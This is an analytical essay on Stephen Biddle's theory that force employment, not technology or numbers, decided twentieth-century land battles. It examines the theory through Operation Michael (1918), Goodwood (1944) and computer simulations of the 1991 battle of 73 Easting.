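# Force employment and skepticism about technology-driven military revolutions

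## The claim that how forces are used matters more than their technology

Force employment is the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an army uses its people and equipment. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that it did more to decide twentieth-century land battles than the quality of weapons or the size of armies. Other scholars have since tested or disputed the idea. If Biddle is right, a new weapon will seldom revolutionize warfare on its own, and the people who have announced such revolutions have mostly been wrong or overstated their case.

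Biddle made this case at length in *Military Power* (2006, first published in 2004), which opens with a series of failed forecasts. In 1914 Europeans expected a short war of movement and got nearly four years of trench warfare. In 1940 Allied leaders expected a similar stalemate, but Germany overran France, which most German planners had not foreseen either. After the October War of 1973 many analysts thought guided missiles had made the tank obsolete, yet by the mid-1990s, after the Gulf War, American tanks were reputed to be nearly invincible. Before the Gulf War, academics, officials and senior officers gave Congress casualty estimates based on computer models, historical analogy and professional judgment. The closest estimate was more than double the true figure, and the next closest was six times too high. Most were off by more than a factor of ten, and some official projections by more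 than a factor of two hundred.

### Three explanations of victory

Biddle sorted the existing theories that forecasters relied on into theories of numbers, technology and force employment, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016).

Preponderance means having more troops, weapons or economic resources than the opponent. In the broadest version of preponderance theory, wars between industrial coalitions are won by the side that can outproduce the other, and generalship is secondary.

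Technological explanations come in two kinds. Systemic technology is the general state of weaponry in an era. Explanations based on it hold that machine guns favored the defender in the First World War and that tanks, aircraft and radios favored the attacker in the Second, whichever side had them. Dyadic technology is one side's lead over its opponent, as when analysts credit the American victory of 1991 to better sights and bombs. The distinction matters because a general improvement in weapons does not change the dyadic balance if everyone shares in it.

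Many soldiers and historians studied force employment, but seldom systematically, and those who built mathematical models of combat usually counted troops and weapons and left out how they were used. Biddle reports that the standard measures of national capability predict the winners of real wars no better than a coin flip. This weakens the case that material decides wars but does not refute it, because population and military spending are crude measures of what an army brings to a battlefield, and they could fail to predict winners even if material did decide battles. The result is a reason to look for another explanation, but it does not show what that explanation is.

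In the 1990s a bolder version of the technological view emerged, known as the revolution in military affairs thesis. It attributes abrupt changes in how wars are fought and who wins them to new technology with doctrine to match. Its advocates saw the Gulf War as the start of such a change. According to Biddle, they expected long-range precision strikes from aircraft and missiles to dominate warfare, ground forces to shrink mostly to scouts, and the struggle for information to replace the breakthrough battle. The thesis encouraged the Pentagon to spend less on training and readiness and buy new equipment sooner. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, identifies the premise he attacked as the belief that the present battlefield differs in kind from those of the past. Biddle argues that armies have faced the same basic problem on the battlefield since about 1900.

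### Why exposure became fatal

Biddle judges that by 1914 firepower had made mass movement in the open suicidal. For much of the nineteenth century, infantry could attack in dense formations because muskets were slow to load and inaccurate beyond a short distance. Through industrialization, armies then acquired machine guns, new artillery and enormous quantities of shells. A soldier walking across 800 meters of open field is in view for about eight minutes, and a single machine gun of 1914 could fire several hundred rounds a minute. Sending more soldiers did not help, because it gave the defenders more targets.

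An army could survive by staying in its trenches, but it could not take ground that way, or destroy an enemy who did the same. Armies needed a way to move and fight without exposing themselves to the enemy's guns. This was possible because gunners using any of those weapons could kill only what they, or someone in contact with them, could find and hit.

By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had developed, through trial and error, a set of methods that exploited this limitation. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. Its tactics are cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressive fire, independent movement by small units, and combined arms. At the operational level, where a commander links many battles into one plan, it adds depth, reserves, and what Biddle calls differential concentration.

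Suppose a company of about 150 soldiers has to capture a farm on the far side of some fields. The soldiers need cover that stops bullets, such as a ditch or a stone wall, and concealment that hides them from observers, such as a hedge, smoke or darkness. They cannot all fit into one ditch, so they break up into small groups. This dispersion also protects them from artillery, since a shell that would have killed twenty people in a crowd now kills one or two. Where the route has no cover, the company relies on suppression. Machine guns and mortars fire at the farm, less to kill the defenders than to keep their heads down for the half-minute in which a squad runs across the gap. That squad then fires while another one moves. The usable folds in the ground differ every few meters, so an officer at the rear cannot pick each group's route, and sergeants and lieutenants have to choose for themselves.

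Combined arms means using infantry, armor, artillery, engineers and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. A tank can destroy a bunker that would stop the infantry. But its crew sees poorly, and a soldier hiding in a hedge with an antitank weapon can kill them, so the infantry clears the hedge. Artillery can suppress the defenders of a whole farm but cannot occupy it. If there is a minefield in front, the others cannot advance until engineers clear a path.

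Defenders also use cover, concealment and dispersion, but these are not enough. The attacker chooses the time and place, and can move troops from quiet sectors to build up overwhelming numbers there, which Biddle calls differential concentration. A defender who has to watch the whole front will be outnumbered at that point on the first day. If all the defending troops are in one forward line, the attacker's artillery has a single target, and there are no troops behind the line when it breaks.

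The defender's remedy is depth, with hidden positions spread over several miles and few troops at the front. Attackers run into one position after another, lose people and coordination at each, and may outrun the artillery that was suppressing the defense. Meanwhile the defender learns where the main attack is and moves reserves there to block it or counterattack. An attacker who gets through the full depth before enough reserves arrive has achieved a breakthrough, which is rare, and can wreck supplies and headquarters in the rear, often with few lives lost. A more cautious attacker takes a few miles, stops and digs in.

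These methods are hard to use because each has drawbacks for the army that adopts it. Officers can't see dispersed soldiers, so frightened ones can lie still. Covered routes are slow. Suppressive fire has to stop just as the assault arrives. If it stops too early, the defenders can return to their guns, and if it stops too late, the shells hit friendly troops. A commander who defends in depth must plan to lose ground and must keep troops in reserve even when the front line is begging for them. To manage this, an army needs capable junior leaders and branches that have long practiced together. *Military Power* adds political obstacles, including rulers who do not want junior officers used to acting on their own.

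### What later weapons changed

Biddle's view of warfare after 1918 follows from this account. Aircraft, guided missiles and better sensors have steadily extended the distance at which a soldier in the open can be killed. They have done much less against a squad in a cellar or a tank under trees. A new weapon may therefore transform one battle and barely affect another, depending on how the troops under attack behave. In Biddle's summary, technological change has opposite effects under different kinds of force employment.

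This is called the skill-technology interaction. Better weapons increase the damage an army suffers from its mistakes but change little between equally skilled armies. As systemic technology advances, an army that cannot use the modern system should suffer increasingly severe defeats, while battles between two armies that can use it should look much as they did before. A dyadic lead should likewise bring lopsided victories over an unskilled enemy and modest gains over a skilled one. Over the century, the theory predicts a widening gap between armies that have mastered these methods and armies that have not. Someone who looked only at wars in which the losing army had not mastered them might well mistake that gap for a revolution.

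Planners who ignore how technology and force employment interact will overestimate some enemies and underestimate others. Biddle's examples are the Iraqis of 1991, who were weaker than their equipment suggested, and the North Vietnamese of 1965–72, who were stronger. Planners will also misjudge which weapons to buy, because a weapon can look superb in a study that assumes the enemy will stand in the open and poor in one that assumes the enemy will hide.

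### The formal model

An appendix to *Military Power* turns the theory into equations. The inputs include each side's troop strength and the age of its weapons, the width and speed of the attack, the depth of the defense, the fraction of defending troops who are exposed, and the speed at which the defender's reserves move. The equations calculate casualties, ground gained and the time taken.

*Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) is one of the few attempts to apply the model to a real war, the five days of fighting between Russia and Georgia in August 2008. It measures technology as the average year in which each side's main aircraft and armored vehicles entered service, weighted by the number of each in the operation and then rescaled. Georgia scored 9.59 and Russia 8.18, meaning that Georgia had newer equipment, though Russia had the larger force. Assault speed is the distance from the starting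 line to the objective, divided by the time from the first preparations to the planned arrival. The attacker has broken through if the ground it gains exceeds the depth of the defense.

Some of the model's results are counterintuitive. Above a certain speed, an attack no longer achieves a breakthrough, because hurrying troops give up cover and outrun their support. Faster defensive reserves make a breakthrough easier, presumably because columns rushing along open roads are good targets. As expected, a larger share of exposed defenders also helps the attacker.

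The model failed to predict the Russian breakthrough in Georgia. Russian forces covered about 60 kilometers on August 8, or about 20 on August 11 if one counts only movement against a defended position. Both figures are far above the model's limit for a breakthrough. The model predicts that the Georgians would hold if half of their forward troops were exposed, which is the book's standard assumption for an unskilled defender. The share would have to reach 95 percent for the model to predict a Russian breakthrough. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* attributes the breakthrough to psychological shock, which broke the Georgian units' morale and cohesion.

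This is limited evidence against Biddle. It comes from one short war, the figure for exposure was assumed rather than observed, and the article concedes that two unskilled armies with no overwhelming edge on either side are the hardest case for the model. But Biddle analyzed only one nonmaterial factor, force employment, and left morale to others. Suppression works largely through fear, so an account of battle in which units never panic is incomplete, and observers at a distance can mistake a loss of nerve for a lack of skill.

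### What the theory does not say, and where it applies

In Biddle's account, weapons and numbers still matter. Superior numbers can be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on whether the larger army can keep its soldiers alive long enough to use its advantage. An unskilled army with modern equipment lacks something important, as does a skilled army with old equipment.

Readers have disagreed about how strong this claim is. Kugler (2005), in a review of *Military Power*, took Biddle to mean that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology. Biddle himself makes the stronger claim that force employment mattered more than either in the twentieth century. This ranking is probably the less useful part of the theory. If the value of a better tank depends on whether the enemy has hidden and dispersed, the tank has no single level of importance that can be compared with that of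 skill. The claim that technology's value depends on force employment doesn't require the ranking, and it is the part of the theory that the battles can test.

The book covers mid- to high-intensity land warfare, from regional wars such as those between Israel and its neighbors up to conventional world wars, which is a narrower scope than its title might suggest. Its unit of analysis is the operation, a series of connected battles that stem from one plan. Biddle defines offensive capability as the capacity to destroy the largest possible defending force over the largest possible territory, with the fewest attacker casualties and in the least time. Defensive capability is the reverse. These aims conflict, so an army can do well on territory and badly on casualties.

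Biddle's theory does not cover guerrilla war, war at sea, the bombing of civilian targets, or nuclear, chemical and biological war. He defends this restriction by noting that forty of the forty-six twentieth-century interstate wars in a standard dataset were mainly conventional land wars between armed forces. The theory also does not explain who ultimately wins a war, since a weak but determined state can outlast a strong one that loses interest. Applying it to cyberattack, nuclear deterrence or the economic effects of a technology requires a separate argument.

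The theory is falsifiable within its scope. It would be in doubt if armies that moved and massed in the open regularly beat skilled opponents through better weapons or greater numbers, or if the results of battles between skilled armies swung sharply with each new generation of weapons. Biddle chose two of the book's three historical cases, the Somme in March 1918 and Goodwood in July 1944, because the standard theories and his own predict opposite results for them.

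The most serious threat would come from a change in what sensors can do. The modern system works because complicated terrain gives forces places to hide. *Military Power* allows that a technology able to find and destroy targets reliably, whatever the terrain and however well they had hidden, would overturn the system, but Biddle did not expect one soon. This condition depends on technology alone, since skill in using cover would not help forces that had no cover to use.

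Biddle's theory is hard to test because an analyst who already knows that an army lost can nearly always find exposed troops or missing reserves in its record, and conclude that it had not really mastered the modern system. Used this way, the theory could explain any result after the fact without predicting it. Analysts can guard against this by judging an army's methods from its dispositions and training before looking at how it fared. This is possible in case studies but mostly not in statistical work, because the available datasets do not record force employment and Biddle had to use indirect indicators.

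### Was the modern system itself a revolution?

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a roundtable on the book in June 2005. Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld, and Michael Horowitz with Stephen Rosen wrote critical essays, and Biddle (2005) answered them in *Military Power: A Reply*. Horowitz and Rosen (2005) called the book a major contribution to the analysis of military power. Their title, *Evolution or Revolution?*, is the question on which the book is most open to attack.

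Biddle's own history illustrates the difficulty. Industry supplied new weapons, armies found doctrine to match, and within about four years they were fighting in a different way, which greatly affected who could win. That fits the definition of a revolution in military affairs fairly well, so a believer in such revolutions could accept nearly everything Biddle says about 1914–18 and reply that it describes one. The believer could add that firepower had been growing for decades before anyone learned to fight under it. The lack of a clean break in 1991 would then show little, since armies might still be looking for the doctrine that suits precision weapons.

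*Military Power* treats the modern system as a major innovation, so Biddle does not deny that land warfare can change deeply and fast, only that it has done so since. Almost two decades later, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle, 2023) granted that evolutionary change is still change and that the American military will have to keep adapting. The revolution thesis, by contrast, calls for "dramatic, discontinuous change" in place of the usual updating of doctrine and equipment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an army should rebuild itself around the new technology or fit the technology into methods that already work.

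This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but a theory that counts the modern system as a deep and rapid change cannot rule out another one on principle. Biddle can claim only that the weapons of the following century did not cause one, and that what changed in 1914–18 was how armies used what they had. His scepticism is therefore strongest against technologies that give an army something new to use, such as a longer-ranged missile or a sharper sensor, but still rely on people to use it.

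Artificial general intelligence (AGI) may differ from earlier military technologies because it might itself be able to decide how forces are used. The term means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Much of the modern system is cognitive work, such as a sergeant's choice of cover or a general's decision to keep holding back reserves. All of Biddle's evidence comes from wars in which people made those choices, so an army could buy weapons but needed years to learn how to use its forces well. The stronger his evidence that this skill matters, the more valuable a machine that could supply it should be, at least to an army whose troops could carry out its instructions.

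## The Somme in March 1918 and Goodwood in July 1944

Biddle's historical evidence starts with two battles whose outcomes the rival theories should have predicted correctly. In March 1918 a German force with few tanks attacked on the Somme, in a war where trenches and machine guns had stopped one offensive after another. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Normandy, with thousands of aircraft and more than three times as many tanks as the Germans. Theories based on numbers or on systemic technology predict that the German attack would fail and the British one would succeed, but only the Germans broke through.

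Cases like these are a stronger test because the theories predict different outcomes. Suppose a believer in technology gives the 1918 attack a 5 percent chance of breaking through, while someone who accepts Biddle's theory gives it 50 percent. A breakthrough is then ten times as likely if Biddle is right, so it should multiply the odds in his favor by ten. A victory by an army that was larger, better equipped and more skillful would hardly change the odds, since every theory predicts it.

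The strength of the test depends on how firmly the rival theories predict the wrong result. Biddle also knew how both battles had ended when he chose them, and among hundreds of battles a few will contradict almost any rule. Two such cases can refute the claim that numbers or weapons always decide battles, but finding out how often they do requires large datasets.

### Operation Michael

Operation Michael opened the Second Battle of the Somme on March 21, 1918. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Germans considered the British the most dangerous of the Allies and assigned three armies to attack them on either side of St. Quentin. Germany had a slight overall advantage on the Western Front, with about 190 divisions to the Allies' total of about 175. It used 74 of them in the offensive, according to the Dupuy Institute's *A Comment On The Importance Of Reserves In Combat* (2019). The British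 Third and Fifth Armies, which held the sector, had 26 infantry divisions.

The Germans had nearly three times as many divisions locally, although not all of them attacked at once. But the British and French had also greatly outnumbered the defenders on the Somme in July 1916, and had gained only about six miles in more than four months. Biddle argues that neither numbers nor technology can explain why the German attack went so much better.

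In 1916 the British had bombarded the German lines for a week, which warned the defenders and churned up the ground their infantry had to cross. The German bombardment of March 21, 1918 lasted about five hours. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series on a military historian's blog, explains that this kind of barrage, associated with Colonel Georg Bruchmüller, drove defenders into their dugouts and disoriented them. Much of the fire fell on roads and artillery farther back. Elite infantry then followed close behind a creeping barrage, a moving curtain of shells. They slipped between strongpoints and left later units to deal with the garrisons.

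When the Germans attacked in March 1918, the British were halfway through adopting a defense that might have stopped them. The Germans had developed a defense in depth during 1916 and 1917, and Lupfer's *The Dynamics of Doctrine* studies how they changed their tactics during the war. The British command ordered its own version in December 1917. A forward zone was to delay the attackers, the main fight would take place in a battle zone behind it, and the defenders could fall back to a rear zone. By March the Fifth Army had barely begun to dig the rear zone, and commanders still kept many of their infantry in the forward zone, exposed to the opening bombardment. When the Germans got past these troops, too few defenders remained behind them.

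The Germans broke through but could not exploit the breakthrough. They advanced up to 40 miles and captured more than 75,000 British soldiers. In about two weeks each side lost roughly a quarter of a million men killed, wounded, missing or captured. The Dupuy Institute attributes the end of the advance in early April to British and French reserves that arrived by rail. The attackers had also outrun their supplies, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *operation michael*, and much of their route crossed ground that the fighting of 1916 had wrecked.

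This is the background to an objection in the Ashbrook Center review. Military historians widely agree that the German army fought more skillfully than its opponents in both world wars, yet Germany lost both because of Allied material superiority and its own bad strategy. Biddle's theory is about operations, so losing the war does not contradict it. But numbers also mattered within the March 1918 offensive, because the Allies had reserves to send and American troops were arriving to replace their losses. German methods help explain how the front broke, but not why the breakthrough brought no decisive result.

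### Fog, tired troops and a thin front

Fog covered much of the battlefield on the first morning. British machine gunners were supposed to sweep the gaps between strongpoints, but could not see the Germans passing through. The fog also made it harder for German units to keep their direction and stay in contact, but it concealed them without requiring any skill on their part.

A later attack shows how hard it is to separate the effects of fog and force employment. On March 28 the Germans struck the Third Army near Arras in clear weather, using similar methods, and failed within a day. The lack of fog might explain the failure, but the defenders had also organized their zones better and put fewer men in the forward one, as Biddle's theory recommends. Biddle considers fog and German mass as explanations for Michael's success but still credits force employment. The failure at Arras fits his view,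 but it also fits the view that the new methods needed fog.

The weakness of the Fifth Army is a more serious problem for Biddle's interpretation. It had 12 infantry divisions for about 42 miles of front, while the Third Army had 14 for about 28, and the Germans advanced farthest against the Fifth. Many of its soldiers were worn out from Passchendaele the previous autumn. It had recently taken over part of its line from the French and lacked the labor to fortify it. Its defense may therefore have been shallow partly because it had too few people, which would make the shallowness a result of preponderance as well as skill. Surprise is easier to reconcile with his account, since a short bombardment was part of the German method and gave the Allies less time to bring up reserves.

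### Operation Goodwood

By July 1944 the Allies had been ashore in Normandy for a month and were running out of room. The British planned to attack from a small bridgehead east of the River Orne, northeast of Caen, and drive south toward Falaise, 35 kilometers from Caen. *Breakthroughs* (Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues, 2009), a study of five armored battles of 1944, estimates the forces available on the eve of the attack as follows.

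| | British and Canadian | German | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and assault guns | 1,300 | 380 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Field guns | 720 | 197 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Anti-tank guns | 1,214 | 148 | 8.2 to 1 |
| Personnel | 160,000 | 70,000 | 2.3 to 1 |

The German tank figure is uncertain. The same study elsewhere gives 270, and HistoryNet gives 330, but the British had a large advantage in tanks by any of these counts. On the first day, about 4,500 Allied aircraft faced perhaps 100 German ones. The British fired about 80,000 shells that day, and the Germans fired 4,500.

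The Germans defended in five layers. Infantry held the villages at the front. Behind them, the 21st Panzer Division, with extra assault guns and heavy tanks, occupied a belt of strongpoints. Next came 78 high-velocity 88-millimeter guns, many of them on the Bourguébus Ridge, 6 to 8 kilometers from the British starting line. The 1st SS Panzer Division waited in reserve, and part of the 12th SS Panzer Division was farther back. The prepared positions were about 12 kilometers deep, but according to HistoryNet, British intelligence had estimated no more than 8 kilometers (5 miles).

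On July 18 Allied bombers dropped about 7,000 tons of bombs, knocking out 53 of the 110 German tanks and assault guns in the target area and leaving many of the surviving soldiers too dazed to fight. The paralysis lasted about two hours. At 9:30 the leading British tanks drove past the village of Cagny without meeting serious resistance. An hour later Cagny's defenders had recovered and were firing on the Guards Armoured Division, which lost 60 tanks that day.

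The 11th Armoured Division, in the lead, reached the slopes of the ridge late in the morning with almost none of the support it needed. Its infantry brigade was clearing two villages in the rear until 2:45 in the afternoon. Most of its artillery was out of range. The only controller with a radio that could reach the aircraft overhead had lost his vehicle early in the battle. The bombers had dropped little on the ridge and nothing behind it, so the German guns there were largely intact. The division attacked three times and lost 126 tanks, about half its strength. Another armored division was stuck behind it because the British had cleared only three lanes through their own minefield, each wide enough for a single tank.

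In three days at Goodwood, the British advanced about 10 kilometers and lost some 400 tanks and 5,000 men. Posen and colleagues put German losses at 110 tanks, 2,500 prisoners and perhaps 1,500 other casualties. About two-thirds of the disabled British tanks were repairable, but the repairs came too late to help the attack.

### Whether the British should have broken through

The totals make a British breakthrough look more likely than it was. Preponderance theories also consider how many troops a defender has per kilometer of front, and by this measure the Germans were strong. They had the equivalent of 29 full-strength infantry and tank battalions on a front of about 20 kilometers. The British did not have room to use all their battalions, so those that fought on the first day outnumbered the Germans by only about two to one. Posen and colleagues conclude that the density of the defense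 outweighed the attackers' greater numbers. A preponderance theorist who looked at density might well have predicted the British failure.

German tanks and anti-tank guns were better than their British counterparts, so a believer in dyadic technology could make a similar reply. Biddle rejects German tank quality as the explanation, and the second day gives him some support. On July 19 the British attacked the ridge again, this time combining infantry, tanks and artillery. They took most of the objectives they had missed the day before and avoided excessive losses, although the Germans still had the better guns. The British had also given up hope of a rapid advance. On July 20 a Canadian infantry division with tank support attacked the western end of the ridge and ran into the German reserves. The attackers lost about 1,500 men and 56 tanks. Combined arms reduced losses in some attacks but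 could not alone overcome a deep defense with reserves behind it.

Goodwood was fought over the best tank country in Normandy, with few hedgerows to block the attackers. But stone villages stood about a kilometer apart, with open fields between them, and the ridge overlooked the whole approach. Posen and colleagues consider Goodwood about as good a real-world test as one could find of whether material superiority is enough against a competent defender. They concede that the ground may have doomed the attack anyway, though they doubt it. Their doubt seems justified, because the villages were most useful to the Germans when British tanks arrived without infantry to clear them.

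Historians have also disagreed about how much time the Germans had to prepare. Charles Dick argued that they had spent weeks fortifying the area and laying mines. Posen and colleagues reply that the Germans learned the timing and direction of the attack only about 30 hours in advance, drew up the layered defense on July 17, and had no mines in place. The Germans got that warning because the British had to move hundreds of tanks into a cramped bridgehead that was visible from the higher ground the Germans held. Even one day was enough time to redeploy troops in depth.

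The longest dispute about Goodwood is over what General Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces in Normandy, intended. His defenders say he aimed to pin German armor near Caen so that the Americans could break out farther west, so a short advance was not a failure. His instructions of July 15 did limit the objectives. But General Dempsey, who planned the attack, had named Falaise as an objective two days earlier and hoped to reach Argentan, 55 kilometers from Caen. The historian Carlo d'Este concluded that Montgomery wanted a breakthrough too, and Biddle also rejects the defense based on Montgomery's intentions. Even if the attack was meant only to hold German reserves in place, it had to threaten a breakthrough, so why it stopped where it did still needs explaining.

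### Judging skill before the result

Biddle considers the Germans skilled in both battles, and a skeptic may suspect that he does so because they did well in both. For Goodwood, the two sides' plans allow a check. Before any bombs fell, the British had decided to separate their tanks from most of their infantry, over the objections of General Roberts, who commanded the 11th Armoured Division. They also planned to send three armored divisions through a narrow corridor one after another. The Germans had settled on their layout the day before the attack. An analyst could have called the British attack exposed and the German defense deep without knowing who would win. The Goodwood chapter in *Breakthroughs*, from 1994, a decade before *Military Power*, identifies many of the same British faults, although it too was written with knowledge of the outcome.

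Roberts's objection raises a different problem, because at least one senior British officer understood the right method and a superior overruled him. If one commander's bad plan counts as poor force employment, the term covers almost any decision in a battle, and it becomes hard to distinguish a general's mistake from an army's lack of skill.

The record for Michael is less clear. The German high command issued its manual for such attacks on January 1, 1918, and the gaps in the British defense also predated the battle. But a manual does not show how well soldiers followed it. Only some German divisions were fully trained for the offensive, some troops still advanced in dense formations, and the Germans lost about 40,000 men on the first day. If the attack had failed, these facts would have supported the conclusion that the Germans had not yet mastered the modern system.

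At Goodwood, the British suppressed the forward defenders with an enormous bombardment, staged a diversion west of the Orne and sent their tanks in behind a creeping barrage. If they had broken through, a historian could likewise have cited these methods as evidence of British skill, and the lack of German mines as evidence of poor preparation. Judging an army's methods in advance therefore helps only if the analyst also decides in advance which features count and how much. Depth and reserves are fairly easy to judge from maps and orders. The share of troops exposed to enemy fire is harder to establish, and the attempt to apply Biddle's model to the war in Georgia relied on an assumed figure.

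## The 1991 Gulf War and the simulations of 73 Easting

The Somme and Goodwood were informative because the standard theories predicted that the other side would do better. In the Gulf War of 1991, almost everyone expected the Coalition, the American-led alliance that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, to win, so its victory doesn't help decide between the theories. The surprise was how few Coalition troops died. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) gives the Coalition's losses as 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, until then a model of one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high.

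The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* traces where some of the failed prewar forecasts came from. In September 1990 a news magazine reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded, probably based on a head-on attack into Kuwait. The Pentagon then sent more troops and adopted a plan to go around the Iraqi flank, yet in December military medical staff reportedly still expected 7,000 Americans to die in action. Barry Posen, who also analyzed Goodwood, used casualty rates from Normandy and Israel's wars to predict at least 4,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead. In fact, 148 Americans died. The political scientist John Mearsheimer came closer, predicting fewer than 1,000 dead, though that ceiling was still nearly seven times the actual number. He compared the quality of the two armies instead of using a combat model.

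The coalition's low losses did more than its victory to persuade American planners that a revolution in military affairs had begun. If new weapons had kept losses this low, it was reasonable to rebuild the armed forces around them. Biddle set out to show that the weapons could not have had this effect without Iraqi mistakes.

### The battle in the sandstorm

The Coalition bombed Iraq and its army in Kuwait for nearly six weeks before attacking on the ground on February 24. By then it had secretly moved two corps westward, past the end of the main Iraqi line. The Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers. Behind them, Republican Guard divisions, Iraq's best troops, moved with some regular armored divisions into blocking positions to keep a line of retreat open. The American VII Corps reached this force on February 26 and destroyed it in about 41 hours. In the campaign, the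 corps destroyed up to 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armored vehicles of all kinds to enemy fire.

The first of these fights was named after 73 Easting, a map line in almost featureless desert. The 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of the heavier divisions in a sandstorm when it ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division. At about four in the afternoon, a company-sized unit under Captain H.R. McMaster attacked with nine M1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, lighter vehicles armed with missiles and a small cannon. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles. Two neighboring units joined in, and the Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles in all. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

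The Americans were outnumbered. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle 1992) counts 65 American tanks and Bradleys against 91 Iraqi tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, plus some lighter armor.

### Why the usual explanations fall short

Most commentators credited technology, above all aircraft. Bombing destroyed almost half the Iraqi tanks in the theater but less than a quarter of the Republican Guard's, and about 2,000 tanks survived. Many of their crews may never have fought, so Biddle uses a cautious minimum of 600 tanks and 600 other armored vehicles in divisions known to have resisted. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles should have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles, but they destroyed only about 40.

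This argument depends on the Iraqis having fought back. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, describes them as confused and terrified, which fits the border conscripts better than the Republican Guard. At 73 Easting, American crews heard bullets striking their vehicles as they drove within a few hundred meters of the Iraqi positions. Some Iraqi infantry hid until the tanks had passed and then fired rockets at them from behind. After dark, the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves. Another Iraqi battalion within earshot had hours to surrender or leave, but it stayed, and the Americans destroyed it after midnight.

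Better American tanks do not explain the low American losses either. The M1A1 had thick composite armor, a 120-millimeter gun, and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and blowing sand. The Marines mostly had M60 tanks from the 1960s, almost all without thermal sights, and still lost fewer tanks than the Army. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s regularly lost mock battles to a resident force that made very good use of imitation Soviet equipment. The training results are suggestive at best, since no one dies in an exercise and the resident force has fought over the same ground hundreds of times. The Marine evidence is stronger, but it counts only against tank technology, because the Marines had the same command of the air as everyone else.

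The Coalition's flanking plan avoided much of the border defenses, but the main battles against the Republican Guard were frontal assaults on prepared positions that faced the attackers. The Coalition also did not always outnumber the Iraqis where it fought. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size and destroyed it without losing a soldier.

The remaining explanation is the difference in skill. Biddle agrees that the Iraqis fought badly, but doubts that they were so much worse than every other beaten army. The Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 also faced far better soldiers, yet the victors' loss rates were at least ten times the Coalition's. This is the weakest step in his argument because nobody has measured these gaps in skill, so those who credit Iraqi incompetence can reply that 1991 was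 the worst case on record.

### What the Iraqis did wrong

A Western tank crew on the defensive digs a ramp into the ground and waits at the deep end, where the whole tank is below the surface and only the commander looks out. When an enemy appears, the driver moves up to the shallow end, where only the turret shows, and the gunner fires. The Republican Guard instead parked its tanks on the surface and piled sand around them. On a flat plain the piles were visible from thousands of meters away, and they did not stop American rounds, which crews saw go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and out the other side. The Guard had also laid no organized minefields and built no obstacles to slow an attacker.

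The Iraqis also failed to warn their main line. They had placed a few observation posts in front of it, and the Americans evidently destroyed these before anyone sent a message. Armies usually guard against this by treating a missed scheduled radio call as a sign that the post has probably been attacked, but the Iraqi commander did not draw that conclusion.

The bombing made this mistake much worse. Aircraft targeted vehicles, so Iraqi crews had learned to stay outside them and run for shelter when something exploded. When the first American shells landed, many crews mistook them for another air raid and ran from their tanks. In one sector, the attackers saw no return fire for 18 minutes.

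The Iraqis also handled combined arms poorly. Their artillery could not follow moving targets or even mass its fire on a fixed point as the Americans drove past it. When the Iraqis counterattacked that evening, they used hardly any smoke or covering fire.

The Americans, by contrast, kept a tight formation through a long march in a sandstorm, and by Biddle's count the regiment's crews hit their targets with 182 of 215 shots. He argues that this skill, the Iraqi errors and the new equipment worked together. A thermal sight finds a tank at long range only if the tank is above ground. Command of the air drives enemy crews out of their tanks, but they will return if someone warns them in time.

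### Refighting the battle on a computer

To test this, Biddle needed to change one thing about the battle at a time, which was possible because the 73 Easting Project had produced an unusual record of it. After the war, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, joined the Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to survey the battlefield, interview participants and reconstruct the movements of individual vehicles. They then replayed the reconstruction on a three-dimensional simulator for the soldiers, who helped correct it.

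Christenson and Zirkle put this record into Janus, an Army combat simulation that represents each tank, missile team or gun separately on a digital map. The simulated American vehicles follow the routes that the real vehicles took, and the Iraqi vehicles stand where surveyors found them. The program calculates which units can see one another, given the terrain, the weather and their sights. When a unit fires, the program randomly determines whether the shot hits and kills, using the probabilities for that weapon against that target. To imitate the storm, Christenson and Zirkle limited ordinary sights to 400 meters but let thermal sights reach 1,500 meters or more.

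Biddle's starting case reproduced the historical equipment and movements, along with two of the Iraqi errors, the sandpiles and the lack of warning. In this case the Americans lost an average of two vehicles, compared with one in the real battle. He then removed the Iraqi errors, took away American equipment, or made the American advance less skillful.

| Simulated case | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
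|---|---|---|
| Historical battle | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Both errors corrected | None of the two | Almost 50 |
| Only positions corrected | No warning | 5 |
| Only warning corrected | Poor positions | About 2 |
| No thermal sights, warning corrected | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights and no air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
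| Strung-out American advance | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

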